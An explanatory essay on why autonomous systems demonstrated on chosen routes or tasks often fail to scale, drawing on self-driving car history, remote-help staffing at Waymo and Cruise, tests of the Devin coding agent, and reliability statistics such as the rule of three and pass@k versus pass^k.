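# Why autonomy shown on chosen routes and tasks often fails on new ones, and how to predict which pilots will scale

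## What a demonstration of autonomy shows

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and software agents that browse the web, write code or work through a company's records are a newer one. Engineers have demonstrated self-driving cars since the 1980s, but for decades the cars worked well on roads their makers had chosen and not far beyond them. Some later spread across a city, and then to many cities. Anyone deciding whether to extend a working trial wants to know in advance whether it will spread or stay confined to its original conditions. To predict that, they need to look carefully at what people have actually seen the system do.

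### The terms, on the road and in an office

A *demonstration* is a showing that a system can do a task without human control, under conditions its makers chose. A car company that takes a journalist round a route its engineers know well is giving one. For software, suppose that a vendor sells a program for processing invoices, and shows it to a buyer on twenty invoices that the vendor picked. (The case is invented, but ordinary.)

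That program is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. It opens an email, reads the bill, looks up the order and makes an entry in the ledger. A robotaxi's driving system works similarly, with steering and brakes as its tools. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, uses the word more ambitiously. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we should think of an agent almost as an employee or an intern. He was judging agents by that standard when he added, in October 2025, that they "just don't work". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post under the same title, noted that he prefers a different definition.

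A *pilot* is real use of a system at one site or on a limited set of tasks, before wider use. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, began one in 2017, when it invited residents of metropolitan Phoenix to join a public trial of its ride service. The invoice agent enters a pilot when one office lets it handle real bills for three months.

A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions its makers intend it to handle, which for a car means roads, weather and hours (the driving industry's term is "operational design domain"). It can be narrower than a visitor would guess. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, the service left out the city's freeways and the Love Field airport terminals. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which announced the opening, said that driverless testing on the freeways had not begun and that testing at the terminals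 was continuing. For the invoice agent, the domain might be English-language PDFs from known suppliers, entered in one accounting program.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Examples are the first storm for a car that learned to drive in dry weather, or scanned paper bills in German from a second office for the invoice agent. Karpathy said that agents in general were not very good at going beyond what exists on the internet.

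A demonstration can also depend on *human support*, the people who prevent or repair failures. eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* reports that Google's early cars carried a trained safety operator in the driver's seat, ready to take the wheel, and a software engineer alongside to watch the program. A safety record achieved with such support depends on both the car and the people. In a passage quoted in *On Google's self-driving car*, the journalist Burkhard Bilger wrote that the cars had gone more than half a million miles without causing an accident, but always with a human driver there to handle difficult situations. In the same passage, the project's Sebastian Thrun estimated that the cars could go about fifty thousand freeway miles alone before a major mistake.

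Human support can also be out of sight. Karpathy said of the remote staff behind driverless taxis that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he knew nothing about the specifics at Waymo. In an office, human support is the clerk who checks each ledger entry before any money is paid out, and the technician who restarts the agent when a supplier changes its login page.

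### Here, there, and the way between

We can use these terms to separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the system works on the routes and tasks where it was demonstrated, whether it would work on new ones, and what it would take to make it work there.

A demonstration is direct evidence only about whether the system works in that setting, under the chosen conditions. Whether it would work elsewhere depends on what its success relied on. An invoice agent that succeeded in one office because it can read bills may well succeed in a second, but one that its makers had tuned to the layouts of forty suppliers probably will not. Watching the agent run in the first office does not show which kind it is, since both would look the same there.

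Extending a system to a new place takes labour, money and time for new maps or training data, software repairs, staff and permits. How well the system works there today can be a poor guide to how much of this it will need. One system might fail on its first morning in a new city but need only a few weeks of adjustment. Another might drive passably almost anywhere but need years of work before anyone would dare to run it without a human. A buyer who judges only by today's performance will expect too much work for the first system and too little for the second.

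### Three early drives

In the autumn of 1986, a Chevrolet van fitted with computers and named Navlab drove itself along a narrow, winding asphalt path through Schenley Park in Pittsburgh. Robotics researchers at neighbouring Carnegie Mellon University had built it, and in November they showed it to DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work. Thorpe and Kanade (1987), in *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon*, recorded many tens of runs in which the van neither left the road nor hit an obstacle. It moved at only 10 centimetres a second.

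The program sorted each point of the camera image into road or not-road, mainly by colour. Each point then voted for the position of the road, which the program described with two numbers, its angle and its distance from the van. The researchers fixed the road's width beforehand and had the program treat the ground as flat and the road as straight. They knew that none of these assumptions held over a long stretch of path, but all were nearly true within any one image, and a simpler description left fewer ways to go wrong. They also assumed that only one road was in view, so at a fork the program would report whichever branch looked bigger.

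Within those limits, Thorpe and Kanade put the failure rate of the road-finding at close to zero. They also listed what still defeated it: leaves or snow covering the path, the sun coming out suddenly between two images, and light and shadow too strong for the camera. This is unusually good documentation of a demonstration, because it shows readers the limits of the conditions in which the system worked. Such detail gets lost in retelling. Karpathy, for example, described a 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstration to Patel as "a truck that's driving itself on roads".

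Google's first test was far more demanding. In early 2009 the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers of its new car project to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each without human intervention. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team finished one route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. X, the Google laboratory that housed the project, later said the aim in this period was to prove that a car could drive itself at all. It listed the Golden Gate Bridge and the curves of Lombard Street in San Francisco among the hard places the cars drove.

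The thousand miles of public road were far more varied than one park path, but the engineers knew the routes from the start. They could retry each route until the car completed one clean run. Waymo's account lists the completed routes but not the number of attempts. The cars of that time also relied on detailed maps, which people made by driving the roads first. The challenge showed that the team could get a car through any of ten particular routes given months to prepare, but did not show that the car could drive an eleventh without preparation. Waymo drew a similar lesson a decade later, writing that demonstration videos are fun to make and that the real challenge is scaling robustly to millions of rides.

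A friend who worked on the Google project arranged for Karpathy to ride in one of its cars. He told Patel the ride was in "2014 or something like that", but in a June 2025 talk reported by Electrek, he said it was in 2013. The car drove for about half an hour on highways and ordinary streets around Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent.

The project's staff were more cautious in what they wrote at about that time. In April 2014 Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* listed among the unsolved problems teaching the car more streets in Mountain View, the company's home town, which borders Palo Alto, "before we tackle another town". Pritchard (2014), in *Google*, an Associated Press report, said that the company had mapped parts of Mountain View in great detail so that the car's computer could concentrate on moving objects. The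 cars had driven themselves some 700,000 miles, of which a little over 10,000 were on city streets. They still needed human help with turning right on red, with the gestures drivers make to let one another in, and with rain and fog. A half-hour ride can easily take place without testing the car much on any of these.

The drives in these cases happened and the cars performed as described, but people inferred too much from them, including people close to the work. Brin had predicted in 2012 that the public would have the technology within five years, and Chris Urmson, who ran the project, still called 2017 "a pretty great time frame" for people living near Google's Bay Area headquarters. David Alexander, an analyst whom Pritchard interviewed, did not expect self-driving cars on the market until 2025. According to Waymo's timeline, a blind man named Steve Mahan took the first fully driverless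 trip on public roads in Austin in 2015, anyone could hail a driverless ride in part of metropolitan Phoenix from 2020, and San Francisco opened to everyone in 2024. If a ride counts as well as a car, the technology reached the general public in one metropolitan area three years after Google's date and five years before Alexander's.

John Leonard, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not part of Google's project, told Scientific American for *Hands-Off Training* that the performance of Google's cars was amazing, but that robot perception still had major problems to solve before anyone could deploy such cars on a large scale. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on the project, likewise told Fortune (2016) that Google had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the last 10%: construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and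 emergency vehicles.

### The demo-to-product gap

Karpathy calls this experience the "demo-to-product gap". For some kinds of work, a demo is very easy to build but a product is very hard. In his June 2025 talk, which Latent Space summarised, he described a demo as *works.any()* and a product as *works.all()*. In code, "any" is true if at least one case succeeds, while "all" is true only if every case does.

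Karpathy told Patel that the gap is especially large where failure has serious consequences, which is not true of many jobs. He thinks it is true of driving and of production software, where one error can leak the personal data of millions of people, but mostly not of "vibe coding", casual programming in which the user lets an AI write the code and hardly looks at it. This distinction makes sense, because someone who asks an agent for ten slogans can throw nine away and needs only one good one, while a taxi service has to work on every ride. Getting from occasional to consistent success takes a long time. Karpathy estimates that each added "nine" of reliability, as from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the one before.

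Patel objected that the comparison with cars may be too gloomy for today's AI. He argued that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and on giving cars enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, and that large language models already have a good deal of both. Deploying an AI in a new line of work might then be like taking a present-day robotaxi to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. He also noted that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost and said that purely digital work should adapt much faster than anything physical. But he doubted the rest, because he did not know how much ability models really have without further work and saw no "magical generalization" out of the box. They disagreed about distribution shift, meaning how well a general model's competence carries over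 to unfamiliar work, and neither offered measurements.

The consequences of failure help explain why a system that works at one site may have to work much better before the people supporting it can leave, but they are little help in predicting whether it would work at another site. In the pilot office, a clerk catches the invoice agent's errors, so each one does little harm, but the agent may still be useless in an office that runs a different accounting program. Low stakes make a pilot easier to start and keep going, but they do not make the system work elsewhere.

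High stakes have not prevented scaling. In October 2025 Karpathy called driverless deployments "pretty minimal", but by September 2026 Waymo's service had reached 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Autonomy can therefore spread beyond the setting where its makers first showed it, and forecasters have to work out which pilots will scale and how fast.

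## Recording what the demonstration held fixed

To predict whether a pilot will scale, the forecaster first lists every condition that people chose, prepared or repaired for it, because a second site will have to reproduce each condition or do without it.

### What goes on the list

For a car, the list begins with whether the passenger or the company picked the route, and whether staff had mapped the streets beforehand. A map helps the car cope with complicated streets, and the roboticist Ram Vasudevan called it "like a cheat code" in Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps*. Weather, hours and top speed come next. Regulators' files are a good place to look for these, since companies often need permission to change them. Cruise (2022), General Motors' robotaxi company, applied to California's utilities regulator to run its driverless service at all hours and at up to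 35 miles an hour. Readers of the application could tell that the existing service was slower and kept shorter hours.

The record also includes the people who supervised the demonstration. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) listed questions for reporters to ask any company with a "driverless" car. They included whether an employee rides in the car and can stop it, whether a chase car follows, and how many cars one remote worker monitors today, not how many the company hopes for. He had just read headlines about Cruise testing "fully driverless" cars in San Francisco, although each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it and another monitoring it remotely.

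The list should also cover which runs the company showed. Suppose a car finishes a hard route unaided one time in ten. A crew that films ten attempts has a 65% chance of recording at least one unaided finish. The footage of that run would look the same as footage of a car that succeeds every time.

The entries for an agent are similar. Someone picked the tasks, and it matters whether they did so before or after watching the agent try them. Someone may have cleaned the data, logged the agent in to the right programs, or reworded the instructions until these particular tasks worked. Such preparation is the software equivalent of mapping the route. The list should also include retries, hints and the name of whoever judged the results. In the invented invoice demonstration, the vendor might have loaded the list of suppliers in advance, changed the instructions after the seventh bill went wrong,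 restarted the agent twice and then judged the results itself. None of that is dishonest, but somebody in a second office will have to load another list and may need to change the instructions again.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through Californian streets and along a highway. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the car had needed "no human input at all".

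Ashok Elluswamy worked on the video as an engineer and later became director of Tesla's Autopilot software. In 2022 he testified about how the team had made it, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, he said the car used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking itself with no driver. *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, a Zeus News article on the same testimony, reports that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention.

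Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", and that it did not show what customers' cars could do at the time. A company may reasonably film a prototype, but the lawyer who questioned him complained that Tesla had shown the video without "any disclaimer or asterisk". Viewers therefore could not have filled in the record, because they would have needed to know about the map and the number of takes.

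The map matters more for scaling than the repeated attempts do. Better software may be enough to fix a route that takes several attempts, and a company can copy that software to every car. But a car that depends on a special map of one route will need another map for the next, and Tesla was selling cars to people who would drive them anywhere. The testimony doesn't show how badly the car would have done without the map, and nobody appears to have published a run on an unmapped route for comparison.

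### How remote help works

In early 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff to support their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that scenes such as an unusual road closure trigger a request to its remote staff.

Waymo's reply describes the process in more detail. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of helpers, sometimes even when it could confidently go on. A helper with the right training answers, usually within seconds. Meanwhile the software keeps driving and working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer first. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path round an obstacle is best. The software checks any path the helper suggests against what the sensors detect, and can refuse it or delay. On one occasion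 a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

A person steering a car remotely needs a live picture at every moment, so any delay is dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that even 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about four metres in that time. A remote driver also has to stay with one car, while a helper who answers questions can move to another within seconds. If the helper's answer comes late, the car can wait or pull over, which may block traffic but seldom causes a crash.

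According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The software can refuse bad advice, but that is only a partial safeguard, so a record should include helpers' errors as well as the number of helpers.

The companies differ in how much direct control they give their helpers. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its helpers can take direct control at up to 10 miles an hour to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool for shifting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

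### What the published figures count

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often helpers step in, so the best recent number is for staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one helper for about 43 cars. The 70 includes the senior team that deals with collisions and the police, but it counts only people on shift, so the total staff must be several times larger. The 3,000 cars include those parked or charging, so each helper covers fewer than 43 cars in motion.

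Dividing by work done avoids this problem. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles and 34 rides. Rides are the safer measure because the mileage includes driving to the next passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. The service has grown since February, to about 357,000 rides a week in California alone by September, so the ratio may have changed.

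Cruise's numbers date from November 2023, shortly after it suspended its driverless service. The New York Times reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, confirmed a figure of every four to five miles (Gizmodo, 2023), but he was counting the assistance sessions that cars started. He explained in a comment quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* that many of these ended before a person had looked. He also said cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time.

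Cruise employed one remote helper for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, whereas the New York Times counted 1.5 workers per car. Both can be true because the Times included the whole operations staff. The lower staffing figure is consistent with Vogt's statement that each car needs help 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, a helper working without a break could serve 25 to 50 cars, so one for every 15 to 20 leaves some slack for busy moments.

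Tesla gave Markey neither a ratio nor a frequency. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that human supervisors sat in the front seats for the first seven months of Tesla's Austin service. A count of remote helpers in that period would have left out these supervisors, who were the most important people to include.

### Why the trend matters more than the headcount

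The number of helper-hours a service needs is roughly its miles, times the requests per mile, times the hours each request takes. If a fleet drives ten times as far and the other two numbers stay the same, it needs ten times as many helpers. If requests per mile also fall to a tenth, the same staff can cover the extra miles.

In spring, one imaginary pilot needs help every 5 miles and another every 100. By autumn, the first needs help every 50 miles and the second still every 100. The second remains ahead, but it will need more staff as it adds cars, while the first has found a way to remove the causes of its requests for help. If the first can keep doing this, it has better prospects.

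Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no numbers. Outsiders should want those numbers broken down by city, because the overall average can fall when a company adds easier streets. It can also fall when engineers set the cars to request help in fewer situations. That change may be an improvement or a new risk, and crash and traffic-violation records kept alongside the request numbers would help show which.

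Average demand for human help can also hide a shortage of helpers when many cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Suppose 70 helpers each need 30 seconds to answer a request. If 70 cars ask at once, they all have answers in 30 seconds, but if 700 ask at once, the last waits five minutes in the middle of a junction.

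At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. The checks suited a small pilot but had become a weakness in a big fleet, which is a good reason to record such precautions while a pilot is still small.

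### Is remote help a flaw?

Some people in the industry think concern about remote help is misplaced. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, his reply to the Cruise story, that frequent requests are not a safety matter and do not hurt commercial viability. Vogt thought that reducing remote help below 2% to 4% would save little money, and that a human view was often useful. Aurora compares its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and a trucker who takes such advice is still considered the driver.

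In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that for self-driving cars in the decade to 2036, "the key metric will be human intervention rate", because that rate will determine whether the cars make a profit.

Waymo's figures imply that remote help costs roughly 9 cents a mile, or 90 cents a ride, if a helper costs $30 an hour (an assumption, and perhaps a high one, as half of them work in the Philippines). A taxi business can probably afford that. But Waymo told Markey that remote helpers were a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet. The company also depends on mechanics, depot workers and the professional drivers who validate its technology. Brooks points to gig workers who earn around $20 for a small job such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which is as much as remote help costs for about 22 rides.

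Templeton therefore seems right that remote help need not ruin a service. Brooks's test is still good if "intervention" includes help from every crew, and a buyer should ask for the total cost of people per ride and how it is changing. Brooks has an interest here, since his own company sells warehouse robots that work without remote operators. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards his old forecast about driverless taxis, though he called them a "watered down" version.

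### Devin on other people's tasks

An agent used in an office may have no control room to help when it gets stuck, in which case its users have to step in. An early test of Devin, a software-engineering agent from Cognition, gives an idea of how much work that can be.

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 with a video of it completing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* recounts that the developer Carl Brown soon objected that Devin had not done the advertised task and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. Cognition also reported that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, about three times the previous best.

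Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker, of the research lab Answer.AI, then tried Devin for a month on 20 tasks from their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. In one success, Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, which took only a few minutes of a person's time. On another task, a tester spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, then gave up and wrote it in 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to do something the hosting service does not allow.

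The testers could see no pattern that would predict which tasks would work, but there is a possible one in their table. All three successes were among the 11 tasks that involved new projects or research, and none were among the 9 that involved existing code. This is weak evidence, because successes that fell at random would split this way about one time in seven. The six tasks whose entries mention FastHTML or nbdev, tools the team relied on, all failed, and Husain wrote that Devin struggled with the team's internal tools despite "copious amounts of documentation". That fits distribution shift, though the tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

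The test had its own fixed conditions. The testers chose the tasks, and each judged the results by his own standard. They counted one piece of research as a success although its code was not fully correct. They were also heavy users of AI tools who liked to steer the work themselves. But *Testing Devin* (2024), by a developer at Liquid AI, reports a similar experience, with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. The full success was on the simplest task.

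These results are now out of date. The tracking site Amplifying found that users merged 70.4% of the changes Devin proposed to public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the eight weeks to 18 October 2026, up from 60.3% in the eight weeks to mid-August. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places*, from May 2026, reported that Mercedes-Benz had cut a modernisation project from eight months to eight days.

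Devin is clearly far more useful than it was, but the merge rate is not directly comparable to the Answer.AI test results, because users now know which tasks to give it. Cognition itself described Devin as best at tasks with clear requirements, in a review that its partner WWT published. The merge rate also doesn't measure how much a person repaired before merging. Only 13.1% of the merged changes had a review recorded on GitHub. The rest may have needed little checking, or the checking may have happened elsewhere.

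### Two filled-in records

Cruise's San Francisco service and Answer.AI's month-long test of Devin were both pilots. "Open" marks a question that someone judging the pilot would still need to ask the company or the testers.

| Condition | Cruise in San Francisco, to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|
| Route | Riders chose trips within an area that Cruise had picked. It had begun in what it called "simple environments". |
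| Maps | Open: how many staff hours each new district took. |
| Weather | Open: which conditions kept the cars off the road. |
| Hours and speed | In December 2022 Cruise applied to run at all hours and at up to 35 miles an hour. |
| Safety driver | None on driverless rides. |
| Remote help | One helper for 15 to 20 cars. Cars started a session every 4 to 5 miles, including those they resolved alone, and received help 2% to 4% of the time. |
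| Other staff | About 1.5 operations workers per car in all. |
| Runs shown | Paying riders saw ordinary trips. Open: how many trips staff had to rescue on the street. |
| Trend | Open: whether sessions per mile were falling, and on which streets. |

| Condition | Devin at Answer.AI, about a month to January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The testers chose 20 from their own work, one of them impossible. |
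| Tools and data | Devin had its own browser, code editor and command line. The testers supplied passwords and documentation. |
| Instructions | Ordinary written requests. Open: whether other wording would have rescued some failures. |
| Retries and hints | Testers corrected Devin and let it try again, with no fixed limit. |
| Human time | From a few minutes to several hours on a task. Open: the total, and how long the same work takes by hand. |
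| Judge | The testers themselves, by their own standards. |
| Result | 3 successes, 14 failures, 3 inconclusive. |
| Trend | Open: how a current version would do on the same 20 tasks. |

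## Working out how much reliability the record proves

Suppose the invoice agent has processed 300 bills in its first office without an error. An agent that fails on one bill in a thousand would do the same about three times in four, so this record doesn't prove that the agent never errs. It does put an upper limit on the failure rate, which is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

If runs are independent and the agent fails each one with probability *p*, its chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about one chance in five million of handling 300 bills without a failure, so the record all but rules that rate out. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%.

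Statisticians usually use a 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would all succeed only 5% of the time. To find it, they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Under this *rule of three*, the upper bound after 300 runs without a failure is about 1%.

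For the vendor's demonstration on twenty invoices, the bound is about 14%. (The rule gives 15% because it runs slightly high for short records.) An agent that fails on one invoice in seven would still get all twenty right about one time in twenty.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true failure rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what else the buyer knows about the agent. A buyer who looks at twenty vendors whose agents all fail 1% of the time should expect about one of them to have 300 clean runs.

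A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers will probably fix the cause and can then fairly start a new count for the new version, but they can't keep the 299 successes and drop the failure, because a team that did this every time would always have a clean record.

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 bills came from 30 suppliers who each sent ten nearly identical ones, the record may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which would put the bound close to 10%. The bound also doesn't apply to a different mix of bills.

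The same arithmetic works for a record with no successes. Devin completed none of the nine tasks involving existing code in Answer.AI's test, but so short a record is still compatible with a success rate of up to 28%.

### Deaths on the road

When a failure is rare, the rule requires a very long record. In 2013 Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the 2013 rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

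By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, this record could not exclude a death rate more than 200 times the human one. The absence of deaths was therefore hardly evidence either way, though nobody had reason to think the cars were that dangerous.

A clean record was the easiest case Kalra and Paddock considered. They then asked how many miles it would take to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

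| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The numbers in the third column are so large because chance makes small counts unreliable. The typical random variation in a count is about its square root, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on each side. Keeping the interval within 20% of the count takes about 96 events, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last column also allows for the risk that a safer fleet has bad luck and looks no better than human drivers. Smaller improvements take even more miles to detect. Showing that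 cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

The 95% standard is a convention, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Using 50% would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but few people would accept so little confidence in a claim about deaths.

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilots, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the one the paper imagined. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in early 2026, 275 million miles take about 16 months, and the 161 million for injuries take about nine. Showing a 20% improvement in deaths would still take more than 50 years. Companies also change their software many times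 in such a period, so a long record combines results from many different versions of the system.

A buyer judging a pilot can therefore learn much sooner about crashes and injuries than about deaths, because the worst failures are so rare that there are almost none to count. But relying on milder failures means assuming that a system with few of them also has few terrible ones.

### Two agents with the same average

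An average over all runs can hide whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random, so researchers also run the same task several times and report two more numbers. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed.

Two agents might each complete 90% of their runs on ten kinds of invoice. The first always handles nine kinds correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) is 90%, and so is its pass@5 (the chance that at least one does), because trying again never helps. The second has a 90% chance of success on every run, whatever the invoice, so its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while its pass@5 is above 99.99%.

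On 1,000 invoices, 100 of each kind, each agent makes about 100 errors. Once the office knows that the first agent fails on the tenth kind, it can send those 100 invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. With the second agent, any invoice could be wrong, so the clerk has to check all 1,000. The second agent is better only if the office can detect errors easily, for example by checking that totals match. A single retry then cuts its failure rate from 10% to 1%.

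Both numbers are calculated from a limited set of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind for later ones, since an invoice agent that finds its own ledger entry from the previous run, for example, is no longer doing the same task.

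Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of a set of auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single runs. It solved 44% of the tasks every time, 43% some of the time, and 13% never. If it had had the same 69% chance on every task, it would have solved only 5% of them all eight times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, in general, when success rates vary between tasks, pass^k is higher than the average alone would suggest and pass@k is lower.

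Two other models in *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, closely resemble the imaginary pair. Both succeeded on 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% of the tasks all eight times, while Kimi K3 solved practically none that consistently. A buyer who compared only their averages would have missed this difference.

Software tasks show the same mixture. The research organisation METR tracks the progress of AI agents in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only on some attempts.

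A demonstration often shows pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) while the audience thinks it is seeing pass^k (success in all k). In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked a GPT-5 agent to improve on the baseline methods in five machine-learning research problems, with three runs on each. It succeeded in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the solution human researchers had published at a leading conference. Published scores can have a milder form of this problem, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that researchers too often base them on a single run.

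### Twelve measurements of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. An agent might succeed five times out of five and then fail when someone rewords the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

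| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome; whether they use the same kinds of action; whether the actions come in the same order; how much time and cost vary |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives when tools fail; when data formats or tool interfaces change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate; whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails; a score that combines the two |
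| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the harm is when it does |

The formula for consistent outcomes separates reliability from average success. It averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first imaginary agent therefore scores 1.0. The second has *p* = 0.9 on every task, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64.

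With only five runs per task, the second agent would score somewhat higher than this, about 0.71 on average, because it would often succeed five times in a row by luck. An agent that failed every run would score a perfect 1.0, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In tau-bench, an agent handles simulated airline customers' requests for refunds or booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 that those researchers had verified.

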